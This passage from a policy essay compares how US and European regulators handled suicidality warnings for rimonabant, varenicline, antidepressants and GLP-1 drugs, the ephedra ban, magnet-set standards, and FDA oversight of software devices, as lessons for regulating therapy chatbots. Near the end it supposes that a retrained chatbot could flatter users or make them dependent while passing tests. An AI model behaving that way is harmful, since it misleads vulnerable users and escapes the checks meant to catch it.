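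The FDA also asked Sanofi to have a group at Columbia University classify cases of suicidal thoughts and behavior, without knowing who had taken the drug, to get a better count, as Xagena's *Rimonabant* describes. The estimate was one extra case a year for every 300 patients treated, according to Healio's *FDA panel gives thumbs down to rimonabant* (2012). The true figure may have been higher, because 32% to 49% of patients left the trials within a year, and those who felt worse may have been more likely to leave. Only 441 patients had taken the full dose for two years, although Sanofi proposed the drug for lifelong use.

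Sanofi proposed keeping rimonabant from people with a history of depression. But 88% of the patients who reported psychiatric symptoms on the drug had no such history, so screening would have missed most of them. In June 2007 the FDA's outside advisers voted 14 to 0 against approval. Their acting chair, Clifford Rosen, said "we cannot make a decision" until they knew the true frequency of the adverse events. Sanofi withdrew its application a month later (6abc, *Dead end for major diet drug?*, 2008), so the FDA never formally refused the drug.

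The European Medicines Agency reviewed the evidence again that summer and reached a different conclusion. According to its *Procedural steps taken and scientific information after the authorisation* (2009), it accepted that rimonabant roughly doubled the risk of depression and noted that the pattern was similar to what it had seen before approval. It decided that the benefits still outweighed the risks except in people who had major depression or were taking antidepressants, and told doctors not to prescribe the drug to them. In May 2008 it added that depression could occur in patients whose only obvious risk factor was obesity.

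In October 2008 the European Medicines Agency recommended suspending sales of Acomplia. New data suggested that serious psychiatric disorders might be more common than in the original trials, and the agency no longer believed further precautions could deal with them. Some doctors were still prescribing the drug to people on antidepressants, and nobody could identify in advance who was at higher risk, according to Xagena's *Risk of psychiatric side effects is approximately doubled in patients taking Acomplia* (2008). The benefit was also smaller than expected, because patients generally took the drug only briefly.

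Both systems required proof before sale, and both agencies knew about the depression. The American advisers treated the missing information as a reason to keep the drug off the market. The European agency let sales begin with a warning, and each later restriction needed new evidence or a new review. The suspension came 28 months after the authorization.

More than 100,000 Europeans had been prescribed rimonabant by June 2007. If each took it for three months and the FDA's estimate applied to them, the drug caused about 80 extra cases of suicidal thoughts or behavior. Americans avoided this harm and seem to have lost little in exchange. An FDA adviser noted that two approved weight-loss drugs worked about as well, though one, sibutramine, later left the market because of heart attacks and strokes. A trial with 18,695 patients tested whether rimonabant prevented heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular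 deaths. *Rimonabant for Prevention of Cardiovascular Events* (Topol et al., 2010) reported that these occurred in 3.9% of patients on the drug and 4.0% on placebo before the trial stopped early, while serious psychiatric side effects occurred in 2.5% on the drug and 1.3% on placebo.

The European launch revealed how long patients stay on the drug outside a trial and how often doctors disregard a restriction, which the earlier trials could not have shown. But the main danger had been visible before the first sale. The French drug bulletin Prescrire made this criticism at the time in *Weight loss*, noting that the published trials already showed psychiatric effects when the EU authorized the drug.

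### Varenicline and the case reports

The FDA approved varenicline, which Pfizer sells as Chantix, in May 2006. The approval trials enrolled 4,690 patients, mostly for 12 weeks, and showed no sign of suicidal behavior or other serious psychiatric effects. In September 2007 a neighbor killed a musician who had been banging on his door and ranting, and the musician's girlfriend blamed the drug. The publicity led to a "cascade" of similar reports, according to UNIAD's *Suicide Warnings for 2 Anti-Smoking Drugs*, a reposted 2009 news story. By 2009 the FDA had received reports of 98 suicides and 188 suicide attempts among people taking Chantix.

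These numbers could have been far higher or far lower than the number of cases the drug caused. Reporting is voluntary, so many cases never reach the FDA, but publicity encourages people to report and to suspect the drug. Some smokers would have become suicidal anyway. Giving up nicotine can also cause agitation and depressed mood, as an FDA official acknowledged in July 2009, when the agency announced a boxed warning for varenicline and bupropion, another stop-smoking drug (covered in PsychiatryOnline's *Psychiatric, Suicide Risks Lead to Warning on Smoking-Cessation Drugs*, 2009). The FDA had found no clear link between nicotine patches and suicidal behavior, but that comparison could mislead because patches supply nicotine and so ease withdrawal.

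The FDA also required the makers to run a trial large enough to measure the risk. Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline, which made bupropion, paid for the trial, known as EAGLES, and their employees helped design it. Anthenelli, Benowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Neuropsychiatric safety and efficacy of varenicline, bupropion, and nicotine patch in smokers*, describe what they did:

1. They recruited 8,144 people who smoked at least ten cigarettes a day and wanted to quit, at 140 centers in 16 countries. About half had a psychiatric disorder, most often depression or bipolar disorder.
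2. They randomly assigned each person to varenicline, bupropion, a nicotine patch or placebo for 12 weeks. Everyone took two kinds of pill and wore a patch, so neither patients nor staff could tell which treatment was real.
3. At each visit, trained interviewers asked 25 questions about psychiatric symptoms. Follow-up continued for 12 weeks after treatment ended.
4. The main safety measure was the share of people with at least one event from a list that included agitation, hallucinations and suicidal thoughts. Events had to be at least moderate, and common complaints such as anxiety had to be severe.

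The table gives the main results, together with the FDA's own count of clinically significant psychiatric events, which produced higher rates.

| Outcome | Varenicline | Bupropion | Patch | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main safety measure, no psychiatric disorder | 1.3% | 2.2% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Main safety measure, psychiatric disorder | 6.5% | 6.7% | 5.2% | 4.9% |
| FDA's count, no psychiatric disorder | 3.1% | 3.5% | 3.3% | 4.1% |
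| FDA's count, psychiatric disorder | 12.2% | 11.8% | 9.8% | 9.5% |
| Not smoking from week 9 to week 24, all patients | 21.8% | 16.2% | 15.7% | 9.4% |

Among smokers without a psychiatric disorder, those who took varenicline had fewer psychiatric events than those on placebo, which is strong evidence against a common harm in this group. The result is less clear for smokers with a disorder. Their event rate on the main measure was 1.6 percentage points higher with varenicline than with placebo, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 points lower to 3.6 points higher. This is consistent with no harm, but also with harm to up to about one in 28 of these patients. On the FDA's count the difference was 2.7 points, which by a simple calculation is right at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

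The EAGLES trial could not settle whether varenicline causes suicides. About 2,000 people took the drug for 12 weeks, which adds up to roughly 465 years of treatment. If varenicline had raised suicidality by one case per 300 patients a year, as rimonabant did, EAGLES would have recorded one or two extra cases. An effect of that size could easily have gone unnoticed, because 34 people on varenicline and 32 on placebo reported suicidal thoughts or behavior during treatment or the month after it. The trial also excluded people at imminent risk of suicide and people with unstable psychiatric conditions.

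FDA staff also complained about the descriptions of individual events. They had asked for detailed accounts with the patient's own words and any report from family or police, but Celia Winchell, who led the clinical team, said many were unusually uninformative and seemed automatically generated, according to MDedge's *FDA panel gives nod to removing boxed warning on varenicline*. A company that has to produce evidence can still produce it poorly, as companies did with their registration files under REACH. Ten of the FDA's advisers voted to remove the boxed warning, four to change it and five to keep it.

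The FDA (2016) removed the boxed warning from varenicline that December. It said the benefits of quitting outweighed the risk, which was lower than it had suspected, but it kept a less prominent warning, particularly for people with a history of mental illness. That seems a fair reading of the trial. The case reports had made the danger look much greater than it was for most smokers, although a small risk to some remains possible.

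### Smokers who went without

A warning can be a false refusal even if the drug stays on sale. In *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use*, Desai, Good and colleagues (2019) tried to measure how much such warnings reduced the use of varenicline. In the health system for US military veterans, the number of people using the drug each quarter fell 69%, from 32,581 to 10,182, within a year of an FDA advisory in February 2008. Prescriptions under Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, fell 38%. Most of the decline came before the boxed warning of 2009, so even a preliminary notice can have a large effect.

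Desai and colleagues then estimated that about 412,000 more veterans would have taken varenicline through 2016 if its use had stayed at the 2008 level. They assumed that about 5% of these veterans would have quit smoking because they took varenicline instead of nicotine replacement. On that assumption, 20,544 more veterans would have quit, which would have prevented about 454 deaths.

The death figure is speculative. Its quit rate and death rates come from other groups of patients, and one British study found no difference in deaths over two years between users of varenicline and users of nicotine replacement. The FDA was also not solely responsible for the decline. Congress held a 2008 hearing with "suicide-inducing drug" in its title, and the veterans' health system introduced its own suicide-risk checks before treatment. Use in that system had recovered to only 18,909 people a quarter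 by the end of 2018. But varenicline clearly helps people quit, and many people who keep smoking die from it, so the warnings probably led to some deaths.

Warnings had failed in the opposite way with rimonabant, which doctors kept prescribing to people on antidepressants despite them. A regulator that chooses a warning as a compromise between approval and refusal cannot be sure how many people will heed it, or whether they will be the people it was meant for.

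### Antidepressants in the young

The FDA had better evidence of harm when it added a boxed warning to antidepressants in 2004. It had pooled 24 placebo-controlled trials, lasting 4 to 16 weeks, with more than 4,400 children and adolescents. The same Columbia group classified the events without knowing which treatment each patient had received. Suicidal thoughts or behavior occurred in about 4% of patients on an antidepressant and 2% on placebo. No patient died by suicide. In 2007 the FDA extended the warning to adults aged 18 to 24, because a larger set of trials suggested that their risk also rose, though by less. Those trials showed no increase from age 25 to 64, and a decrease from 65 on.

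The drugs also help some young people. *Clinical Response and Risk for Reported Suicidal Ideation and Suicide Attempts in Pediatric Antidepressant Treatment* (Bridge et al., 2007) pooled 27 trials. Among those with major depression, 61% of patients on an antidepressant improved, compared with 50% on placebo, so about one patient in ten improved because of the drug. Across all the conditions in the trials, about one patient in 140 had suicidal thoughts or attempted suicide because of the drug. How to weigh the benefit against the risk depends on how many of the suicidal thoughts would have led to a death, which trials of this size cannot show.

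After the warnings, yearly prescriptions for children and adolescents fell by about a third, from 4.1 million in 2002–2003 to 2.8 million in 2006–2007, according to figures that Desai and colleagues cite. Researchers disagree about whether the decline led to more suicides.

Lu and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Antidepressant Use by Young People and Suicidal Behavior After FDA Warnings and Media Coverage*, used records from 11 American health plans to compare what happened after the warnings with projections of earlier trends. In the second year after the warnings, antidepressant use was 31% below the projection for adolescents and 24% below it for young adults. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs, which Lu's team used as a proxy for suicide attempts, were 22% above the projection for adolescents and 34% above it for young adults. The number of completed suicides did not change detectably.

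The proxy attracted the most criticism. Barber, Azrael and Miller (2014) replied in the same journal, the BMJ, that such poisonings are a poor measure of suicide attempts, because many attempts involve other drugs or methods and some poisonings are accidents. They also pointed to national data on self-harm that showed no matching rise.

Soumerai and colleagues (2024), in *Intended and Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings*, reviewed the 11 studies they considered well enough designed. They found that after the warnings, doctors saw fewer young people for depression, and diagnosed and treated it less often, while poisonings and suicide deaths rose. The FDA had wanted doctors to monitor patients more closely for suicidal thoughts, but they did not seem to do so. These consistent results are a reason for concern, but Soumerai had co-written Lu's study and others in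 the review. The studies also all compare trends before and after 2004, which cannot separate the effects of the warnings from those of everything else that changed in young people's lives at the time.

The argument about deaths depends heavily on which trend one expects. Curtin (2020) found in *State Suicide Rates Among Adolescents and Young Adults Aged 10–24* that the national rate was stable from 2000 to 2007 and then rose by 57% by 2018. If the warnings had caused many deaths, one might expect a clear rise soon after 2004. Those who blame the warnings reply that youth suicide had been declining since the 1990s, so even a stable rate meant additional deaths. Spielmans and colleagues (2020) answer in *Duty to Warn* that population trends are much weaker evidence than randomized trials, which support the warning.

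Spielmans is right about the relative strength of the evidence, but the trials can show only whether the drugs cause suicidal thoughts, not whether a boxed warning helps young people on balance. The fall in treatment is well established, while the rise in suicides is plausible but unproven. The FDA did not have to show that the warning would do more good than harm before ordering it, and nobody ran a randomized trial of different wordings, which might have answered the question.

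### Weight-loss drugs in 2026

Suicidality warnings can also outlast the reason for them. In January 2026 the FDA (2026) asked the makers of Saxenda, Wegovy and Zepbound to remove warnings about suicidal thoughts and behavior. All three drugs imitate GLP-1, a gut hormone that reduces appetite. They had carried the warnings since approval because of reports about older weight-loss drugs, although diabetes drugs with the same active ingredients had no such warnings.

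Reports about the new drugs themselves led the FDA to investigate in July 2023. Reuters had counted 265 reports of suicidal thoughts or behavior in people taking these or similar drugs since 2010, according to KSL's *FDA requests removal of suicide warnings from weight-loss drug labels*. An initial review of the trials found no link, but its estimate was very uncertain because each trial had so few cases. The FDA therefore pooled 91 placebo-controlled trials with 107,910 patients, about 13 times as many as in EAGLES, and found no increase in suicidality, depression or psychosis.

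It also compared 2.2 million people with type 2 diabetes who had started either a GLP-1 drug or a different kind of diabetes drug. After adjusting for differences between the groups, it found no increase in intentional self-harm among those who started a GLP-1 drug. That comparison leaves out people without diabetes who take the drugs to lose weight, but many of the pooled trials were weight-loss trials. Together, the two analyses make a substantial risk unlikely.

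Case reports alone could not show whether varenicline or the GLP-1 drugs caused psychiatric harm, and they cannot show whether chatbots do. The FDA removed varenicline's boxed warning nine years after its first notice about the drug, but it resolved its investigation of the GLP-1 drugs in only two and a half years. One reason is that the makers of the GLP-1 drugs had already run dozens of placebo-controlled trials, many of them to win approval, so the FDA could pool the results without ordering a new trial.

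## Ephedra and small magnets, sold until an agency proved harm

American law does not require trials of dietary supplements or most household goods, so when injuries are reported, an agency has to build the case against a product while people keep buying it. Ephedra, an herbal stimulant, stayed on sale for almost seven years after the FDA first proposed limits on it. Sets of small, powerful magnets largely disappeared from stores in 2012, returned after a court struck down a federal safety standard, and came under a new standard in 2022. Researchers could therefore compare injuries between periods when the magnets were widely sold and periods when they were not.

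### Ephedra and the 1994 supplements law

The Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 put the burden of persuasion on the government. Manufacturers don't need approval to sell a supplement, and they don't have to give the FDA safety evidence for ingredients that were already on sale when the law passed. To ban a supplement, the FDA must show that the product presents a "significant or unreasonable risk" of illness or injury when people use it as the label suggests.

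Ephedra plants contain ephedrine and related compounds, which raise blood pressure and heart rate. Companies sold extracts for weight loss, energy and athletic performance. The FDA's *Final Rule Declaring Dietary Supplements Containing Ephedrine Alkaloids Adulterated* (2004) explains that ephedrine made in a laboratory counted as a drug and could not legally be a supplement ingredient. In 2001 the government seized $2.8 million worth of products that contained laboratory-made ephedrine but were labeled as supplements, apparently without having to weigh their risks against their benefits. The government did have to weigh risks against benefits before it could act against products made with the plant extract.

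In June 1997, after reports of serious injuries and some deaths, the FDA proposed to keep doses in ephedra products below 8 milligrams per serving and 24 milligrams a day, and to tell people not to use the products for more than seven days. GAO reviewed the proposal in 1999 and agreed there was reason for concern, but criticized the FDA for basing the dose and duration limits on case reports. The FDA withdrew those limits in April 2000. A year later, a government inspector general found that reporting systems typically pick up only a small proportion of injuries, so the reports that were too weak to support a dose limit probably also missed most of the harm.

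Poison centers recorded 211 ephedra cases in 1997 and 407 in 1999. The consumer group Public Citizen cited the increase when it petitioned for a ban in 2001. Growing sales or publicity could explain part of the increase.

The National Institutes of Health then commissioned a center at RAND, a research organization, to review the evidence. The reviewers found that ephedra and ephedrine raised the risk of mild to moderate side effects, including palpitations and psychiatric effects, and found limited evidence of short-term weight loss. They also searched the case reports for "sentinel events" and found only 21. A case qualified if records documented the injury, the person had taken ephedra or ephedrine, and an investigation had excluded other explanations with reasonable certainty. For a death, heart attack, stroke or seizure, the person had to have taken the substance within the previous 24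 hours.

The manufacturer Metabolife International had far more reports than that in its own files. GAO told Congress in July 2003 that 14,684 of the company's records of health-related calls from customers described at least one adverse event. GAO identified 92 serious events, including heart attacks, strokes, seizures and deaths. Most of the people with serious events whose dose was recorded had stayed within the recommended amount. Supplement makers had no legal duty to pass on such reports at the time. Congress did not require them to report serious events until 2006, two years after ephedra had left the market.

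The FDA announced the ban in February 2004, and it took effect that April. By then investigators had possibly linked more than 150 deaths to ephedra, according to The Legal Examiner's *10th Circuit Court of Appeals in Denver Rules on Ephedra*, a law-firm blog post. Nobody established how many ephedra had caused, and the law did not require the FDA to. The FDA argued that it had to show a risk, not an injury to a particular person, and that a risk is unreasonable if it outweighs the benefits. Its case combined the reports with clinical studies and ephedrine's known effects on the heart. Since the FDA considered ephedra's benefits trivial or short-lived, even a fairly small risk of a stroke was enough. The threshold *B* / (*B* + *H*) gives the same result, because it falls toward zero as the benefit shrinks.

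Nutraceutical, a Utah company that sold ephedra, sued. In April 2005, federal judge Tena Campbell ruled that the FDA should not have weighed risks against benefits and had no evidence that 10 milligrams a day was dangerous. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed her ruling in August 2006 and upheld the ban at any dose, as SupplySide Supplement Journal's *Court Backs FDAs Ephedra Ban, Risk-Benefit Ruling* reported. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in May 2007.

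The company's lawyer, Jonathan Emord, objected that regulators mainly use risk-benefit analysis for medicines and that the 1994 law contains no such test, according to Nutraceuticals World's *Battle Against Risk Benefits Continues* (2007). He feared that the FDA could now remove any supplement it disliked. His concern had some basis, since few supplement sellers have good evidence of a benefit to weigh against the risk. But the FDA still needed substantial evidence of risk, and collecting it for ephedra took years even though doctors already knew what the drug did to the body.

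### The first magnet standard

The magnets are usually balls about 5 millimeters across, sold in sets of a hundred or more as desk toys since about 2009. If a child swallows two, they can attract each other through the walls of the bowel and cut off the blood supply to the tissue in between. In its second magnet standard, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates household goods, described a study of 596 patients at 25 children's hospitals (CPSC, 2022). About 46% needed endoscopy, surgery or both, and 9.6% had complications such as a perforated bowel.

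To issue a safety standard, CPSC must show that the standard is reasonably necessary to reduce an unreasonable risk, that its benefits bear a reasonable relationship to its costs, and that no less burdensome option would be adequate. EPA had to meet much the same test when it tried to ban asbestos.

CPSC got quicker results from companies' duty to report. A distributor must tell the agency if it has information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product violates a safety standard, has a defect or creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury. According to *Zen Magnets, LLC v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (Ebel, 2016), the agency used this duty in May 2012 to require the 13 leading distributors of magnet sets to report what they knew. By July, ten had agreed to stop importing and distributing the sets. CPSC filed complaints against the other three, and two of them later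 settled, leaving only Zen Magnets. Companies had sold 2.7 million sets from 2009 to 2012, but sales then fell below 25,000 a year.

In October 2014 CPSC issued a standard to keep the magnets from returning to the market. It required each magnet in a set to be either too large to swallow easily or too weak to do this kind of damage. The Tenth Circuit temporarily suspended the standard on April 1, 2015, the day it was due to take effect, according to Mintz's *Tenth Circuit Stays April 1 Effective Date of CPSC's Magnets Safety Rule* (2015). In November 2016 the court set the standard aside by two votes to one.

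Ebel, writing for the majority, found three gaps in CPSC's case:

- CPSC estimated that the standard would prevent about 900 injuries a year, but it used data from before the 2012 recalls. Injuries had since fallen, and CPSC had not explained why they would rise again without a standard.
- CPSC based the estimate on 86 emergency-room reports, and only nine of them definitely involved magnet sets. The other 77 "possibly" did.
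- Teachers and researchers had told CPSC that they used the magnets to model things like proteins and lattices, and CPSC had not assessed what they would lose.

The dissenting judge, Robert Bacharach, thought the evidence was sufficient. Doctors had reported a sharp increase in injuries after the sets became popular. CPSC had used data from earlier years because they showed what happened when companies could sell the magnets freely, and nobody had objected to that choice while the agency was writing the standard.

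Bacharach had the better argument about which years of injury data to consider. Injuries fell after the recalls, so the decline was weak evidence that no standard would be needed once other sellers could enter the market. The majority's complaint about the word "possibly" is more reasonable, since the true number could have been anywhere from about 90 to 900 injuries a year. But it meant that gaps in hospital records counted against CPSC, even though doctors write those records to treat a child, not to identify a brand.

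### Injuries after the magnets returned

Three analyses compare emergency visits before, during and after the years when the magnets were mostly off the market. CPSC did one for its second standard. *Pediatric Magnet Ingestions After Federal Rule Changes, 2009-2019* (Flaherty, Buchmiller and colleagues, 2020) is another, and HealthDay (2020) reported its rates. *Magnet Ingestions in Children Presenting to Emergency Departments* (Reeves and colleagues, 2020) is the third. The yearly figures used here for that study come from a specialist blog post, gutsandgrowth's *Outcome of Zen Magnets v Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2020), and the "before" figure is calculated from the study's total.

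| Analysis | Measure | Before | Mostly off the market | After the 2016 ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPSC | Visits a year | 2,300 (2010–2013) | 1,300 (2014–2016) | 2,400 (2017–2021) |
| Flaherty and colleagues | Visits per 100,000 children | 3.58 (2009–2012) | 2.83 (2013–2016) | 5.16 (2017–2019) |
| Reeves and colleagues | Visits a year | About 2,200 (2009–2012) | 1,598 (2013–2016) | 2,826 (2017–2019) |

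All three use the same federal database, which collects short descriptions of injuries from a sample of emergency departments and scales them up to the whole country, so they don't independently confirm one another. Poison-center records provide a separate check. Nationwide Children's Hospital's *Calls to Poison Centers about High-Powered Magnets Increased by 444%* (2021) reports 5,738 calls about children and magnets from 2008 through October 2019. The yearly average fell by 33% while the sets were off the market, then rose by 444%. Emergency visits did not double in either CPSC's figures or Flaherty's rates, so some of the increase in calls may reflect greater awareness of the danger.

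There was no comparison group, and other changes could have affected the numbers. Industry groups raised several when they challenged the second standard, including that children were swallowing more small objects of every kind. But Moritz (2025), in *MagnetSafety.org v. Consumer Product Safety Commission*, pointed out that magnet cases began to increase in 2017, before the general increase in the groups' own graph. Research described by the American Academy of Pediatrics (2021) found that the number of swallowed objects stayed roughly level from 2017 through 2021, while the share that were magnets or batteries rose.

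The groups also blamed weaker enforcement. Moritz replied that CPSC had carried out 20 magnet recalls from January 2010 through May 2022, covering more than 13.8 million units. That total does not show whether enforcement weakened in particular years, so the reply only partly answers the objection.

A more serious problem is that hospital staff did not record the type of magnet in about three quarters of cases. CPSC left out kitchen magnets and ordinary magnetic toys when it could identify them, but most cases in its estimate still involve unidentified magnets. The yearly figures are also noisy, ranging from 2,900 in 2017 to 1,800 in 2019.

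The studies cannot isolate the effect of the 2014 standard either, because sales had collapsed two years before CPSC issued it. They are better evidence of what happens when the magnets are hard to buy, whether because of recalls or a standard. That evidence is fairly convincing, because any other explanation would have to account for both the fall and the rise in visits. If visits had stayed at the 2014–2016 level, there would have been about 5,500 fewer from 2017 through 2021. Not all of those children suffered lasting harm, as swallowed magnets often pass without treatment.

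A CPSC commissioner said the judges who ruled in 2016 had "created an avoidable tragedy" (CPSC's *New Safety Standard for Small Powerful Magnets Will Save Kids*). The ruling seems to have led to many injuries, but CPSC also took almost six years to replace the standard.

### The second standard

The September 2022 standard covers magnet sets and magnets in jewelry and other amusement products, but exempts those sold only for education, research or professional use. This time CPSC based its main estimate on injuries it could clearly link to the products, a little over 700 a year, and put their cost at $51.8 million. It counted the unidentified cases, which would have added $167.9 million, only in its upper bound. The standard would cost consumers and sellers between $2 million and $35 million a year, so the benefits exceeded the costs even on the most cautious assumptions.

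CPSC had asked for data on the magnets' sales and their value to consumers, but nobody supplied any. When the industry groups later called the cost estimate guesswork, Moritz held that an agency may make a reasonable prediction from limited evidence if the people who could have supplied better evidence did not. The burden of persuasion stayed with CPSC, but companies could no longer gain much by withholding their figures. The Tenth Circuit upheld the standard in March 2025.

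CPSC could prove its case partly because the injury is distinctive. An X-ray can show the magnets, and a bowel trapped between two magnets has no other cause, so CPSC did not have to separate its cases from a large number that would have happened anyway. The hard part was identifying which product the magnets came from, whereas with chatbots it is showing what caused the injury.

### Testing children's products before sale

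Toys with the same magnets come under a stricter law. The Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008 requires the maker of a children's product to have an outside laboratory test it against the applicable safety rules, and to certify that it complies, before selling it. The act also made an industry toy standard binding. That standard prohibits toys for children under 14 that contain a loose magnet that is both small and strong, or that release one after a tester has soaked, dropped, twisted, pulled and crushed the toy.

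Recalls of toys for breaking the magnet rules fell substantially after 2010, which CPSC takes as a sign that the toy standard works. In its sample of emergency visits from 2010 through 2021, only 13 of the 310 cases where the product type was identified involved toys covered by the standard. These figures can't isolate the effect of outside testing, because the industry had added magnet requirements in 2007 and Congress made them binding at about the same time as it required the tests.

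Testing before sale also depended on earlier injuries. The industry wrote its magnet requirements because children had been seriously hurt or killed, and a laboratory can only test for hazards that someone has thought to put in the standard. The age limit left another gap because sellers could label magnet sets for people aged 14 and over, while most of those who swallowed the magnets were younger. Many had found them at home or got them from friends.

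Outside testing is hardest on small makers because testing a design costs about the same however many copies they sell. If the tests cost $1,000, they add $10 to the price of each toy for a workshop that makes 100, and one cent for a factory that makes 100,000. After complaints from makers of handmade toys and clothes, Congress in 2011 allowed registered small-batch manufacturers to skip some of the outside tests. These manufacturers must still meet the safety rules and use an outside laboratory to test for hazards such as lead paint.

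### How many deaths before a recall

Companies withdraw only some ordinary products after a few deaths, though people who want stricter rules for chatbots sometimes say that a recall would be required. Most magnet distributors stopped selling in 2012, mainly because of reports of injured children, and ten years later the CPSC knew of only seven deaths from swallowing such magnets, two of them outside the United States. Peloton recalled its Tread+ treadmill in 2021 after one child died, though it resisted at first. But Fisher-Price sold the Rock 'n Play, an inclined sleeper for babies, for about ten years, and more than 30 infants had died in it by the time of the 2019 recall.

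CPSC usually has to persuade a company to agree to a recall. If the company refuses, the agency must prove in a formal proceeding that the product is a substantial hazard, and sales may continue in the meantime. An infant's death during sleep can have many causes, so it is also harder to trace to a product than an injury where a surgeon removes two magnets from a child's bowel.

A recall also covers only specific companies' products, and CPSC can order one only after people have bought the products. In late 2018, a CPSC contractor found 69 online sellers of magnet sets. In 2020, only nine of them were still selling the sets, but 29 new sellers had appeared.

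## Medical devices and software that changes after approval

A drug keeps the same formula while it is on sale, so its trials can stay informative for decades. A medical device that runs on software may change every month, and any change could invalidate earlier test results. The FDA, which regulates both, has had to decide which device updates need new proof. It is now considering how to apply that approach to chatbots that offer therapy.

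### Three routes to the American market

American law sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Makers of the lowest-risk devices can generally start selling without a review. The rest need one of three kinds of authorization, which the FDA described in a briefing paper for its outside advisers, *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025).

| Route | Used for | What the maker must show |
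|---|---|---|
| Premarket notification, or 510(k) | Low to moderate risk, with a similar device already legally on sale | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to the earlier one, meaning as safe and effective |
| De Novo classification | Low to moderate risk, with no similar device on sale | The FDA's general rules, plus any special ones for the new type of device, are enough to make it reasonably safe and effective |
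| Premarket approval | High risk | The device is safe and effective on its own evidence |

The maker has to persuade the FDA on every route, but under 510(k) it only has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. That is usually easier, but any weakness in the evidence for the earlier device carries over to the new one. If each new device differs slightly from the one before, the tenth may have little in common with the one tested in a trial.

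A therapy chatbot would probably need one of the other two routes, because the FDA has not authorized any therapy chatbot to compare it with. The first company to succeed will have to find out how much evidence the FDA wants, and its competitors can then use its device as their comparison. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer, told the trade news site MedTech Dive that "no one really wants to be the guinea pig," so many companies are sticking to products the FDA doesn't regulate until it clarifies what it needs.

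By late 2025 the FDA had authorized fewer than twenty digital devices for mental health, none of which used AI. Most require a prescription, and they treat or help diagnose conditions such as insomnia, depression and attention deficit disorder. For software that delivers behavioral therapy alongside usual care, the FDA's special rules require well-controlled clinical trials. People in mental health trials often improve on a placebo, so the FDA wants the comparison group to use a sham app that matches the real one except for the therapy. A sham chatbot would be hard to design, because one that chats sympathetically but offers no therapy might still make people feel better or make them dependent on it.

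### Approving changes in advance

A change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness ordinarily requires a new submission to the FDA. The agency gives the example of selling a prescription device over the counter, since people without medical training need different instructions. If this rule applied to every important software update, it would also cause false refusals. A company that discovered its chatbot was failing to recognize some suicidal messages might have to wait for the FDA to review the fix before releasing it.

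The FDA's solution is the predetermined change control plan, which it approves together with the device. It accepted the first such plans in 2020, several years before Congress explicitly authorized them, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Suppose a company wants to keep improving the part of a therapy chatbot that detects suicidal messages. In outline, the plan would work like this:

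1. The company specifies the changes it expects to make and their limits. It may retrain the detector on new messages, for example, but not extend the chatbot to other illnesses.
2. It specifies how it will test each new version and what counts as a pass. The new detector might have to catch 95% of the dangerous messages in a fixed set, with no more false alarms than the old one.
3. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the original application.
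4. The company later retrains the detector and runs the tests. If the new version passes, the company can release it without another application, and it tells users about the change.
5. The company tracks how the device performs in use and gives notice if it departs from the plan. A significant change that the plan does not cover needs a new submission.

The consultancy Innolitics, which helps companies get AI devices through FDA review, compares this to writing software tests before the code, except that the FDA approves the tests. The device maker has to persuade the FDA only once, about the method. It must then produce evidence for each update, but does not have to convince anyone before releasing it.

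This arrangement seems good for a component with one measurable job. It suits a whole chatbot less well, because retraining can change the chatbot's manner in ways nobody thought to test. A new version could pass every test for suicidal messages and still flatter users more than the old one did. If it made some users dependent over several months, an afternoon's test would not detect that.

Many companies also build their products on another company's model, which may change without their agreement. In 2024 Innolitics asked the FDA whether rerunning a performance test every night would be enough to catch such a change. The FDA currently holds that the device maker must evaluate the finished product, whoever supplied the model. It has suggested that model developers could give it confidential files about their models, which device makers could cite in their applications. One lawyer compared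 this to a gel capsule supplier that gives its recipe to the FDA but not to the drug companies that buy the capsules. But submitting the files would be voluntary, and the FDA acknowledges that model developers have little incentive to disclose much.

### A hypothetical therapy chatbot

On November 6, 2025, the FDA asked its digital health advisers about a hypothetical chatbot, built on a large language model, that doctors could prescribe to adults with major depression who were not in therapy. The patient in the FDA's scenario had repeatedly refused therapy but was willing to try software at home.

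The advisers saw real benefits, including shorter waits and support for people who get no care now. They also listed risks such as missed signs of self-harm, made-up advice and dependence. The FDA's minutes, *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), record what evidence they wanted before sale:

- A comparison with something better than a waiting list. People on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, so a trial against one can credit the chatbot with improvements that come from attention or hope.
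- As few excluded patients as possible. The EAGLES trial of varenicline had left out people at imminent risk of suicide, and a chatbot trial that did so would reveal little about the users in most danger.
- Measures of how well patients function in daily life, in addition to the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire.
- The rate at which the device misses safety events.
- Testing in stages, starting with clinicians overseeing the device.

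Starting with clinicians protects participants, but it doesn't show how the chatbot would perform without clinicians. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth told the advisers about a randomized trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot his team built. Participants' symptoms improved substantially, but staff read every message in near real time and stepped in when necessary. A patient using the imaginary device alone at home might not have that protection.

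The FDA then asked about wider uses, and the advisers wanted more evidence for each one.

| Use | What the advisers wanted |
|---|---|
| Over the counter, for adults with diagnosed depression | Mild cases only, evidence as strong as for supervised use, a way to verify the diagnosis, and long-term safety data |
| Over the counter, diagnosing and treating depression by itself | Close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses, extensive randomized trials, and a way to stop or get help when the device is uncertain |
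| The same for several conditions involving sadness | A very high bar, with long-term research and monitoring |
| Patients aged 21 or under | Large pediatric trials and continuous clinician oversight, with strong discomfort about any use without a prescription |

The prescription patient, an adult with a diagnosis and a doctor, was close to the easiest case. Many people who confide in ordinary chatbots have neither, and some are teenagers. The advisers therefore wanted the most evidence for circumstances much like those in which people already use chatbots, though an ordinary chatbot does not claim to diagnose anyone. The committee's chair had said at the start that the meeting would not focus on generally available tools.

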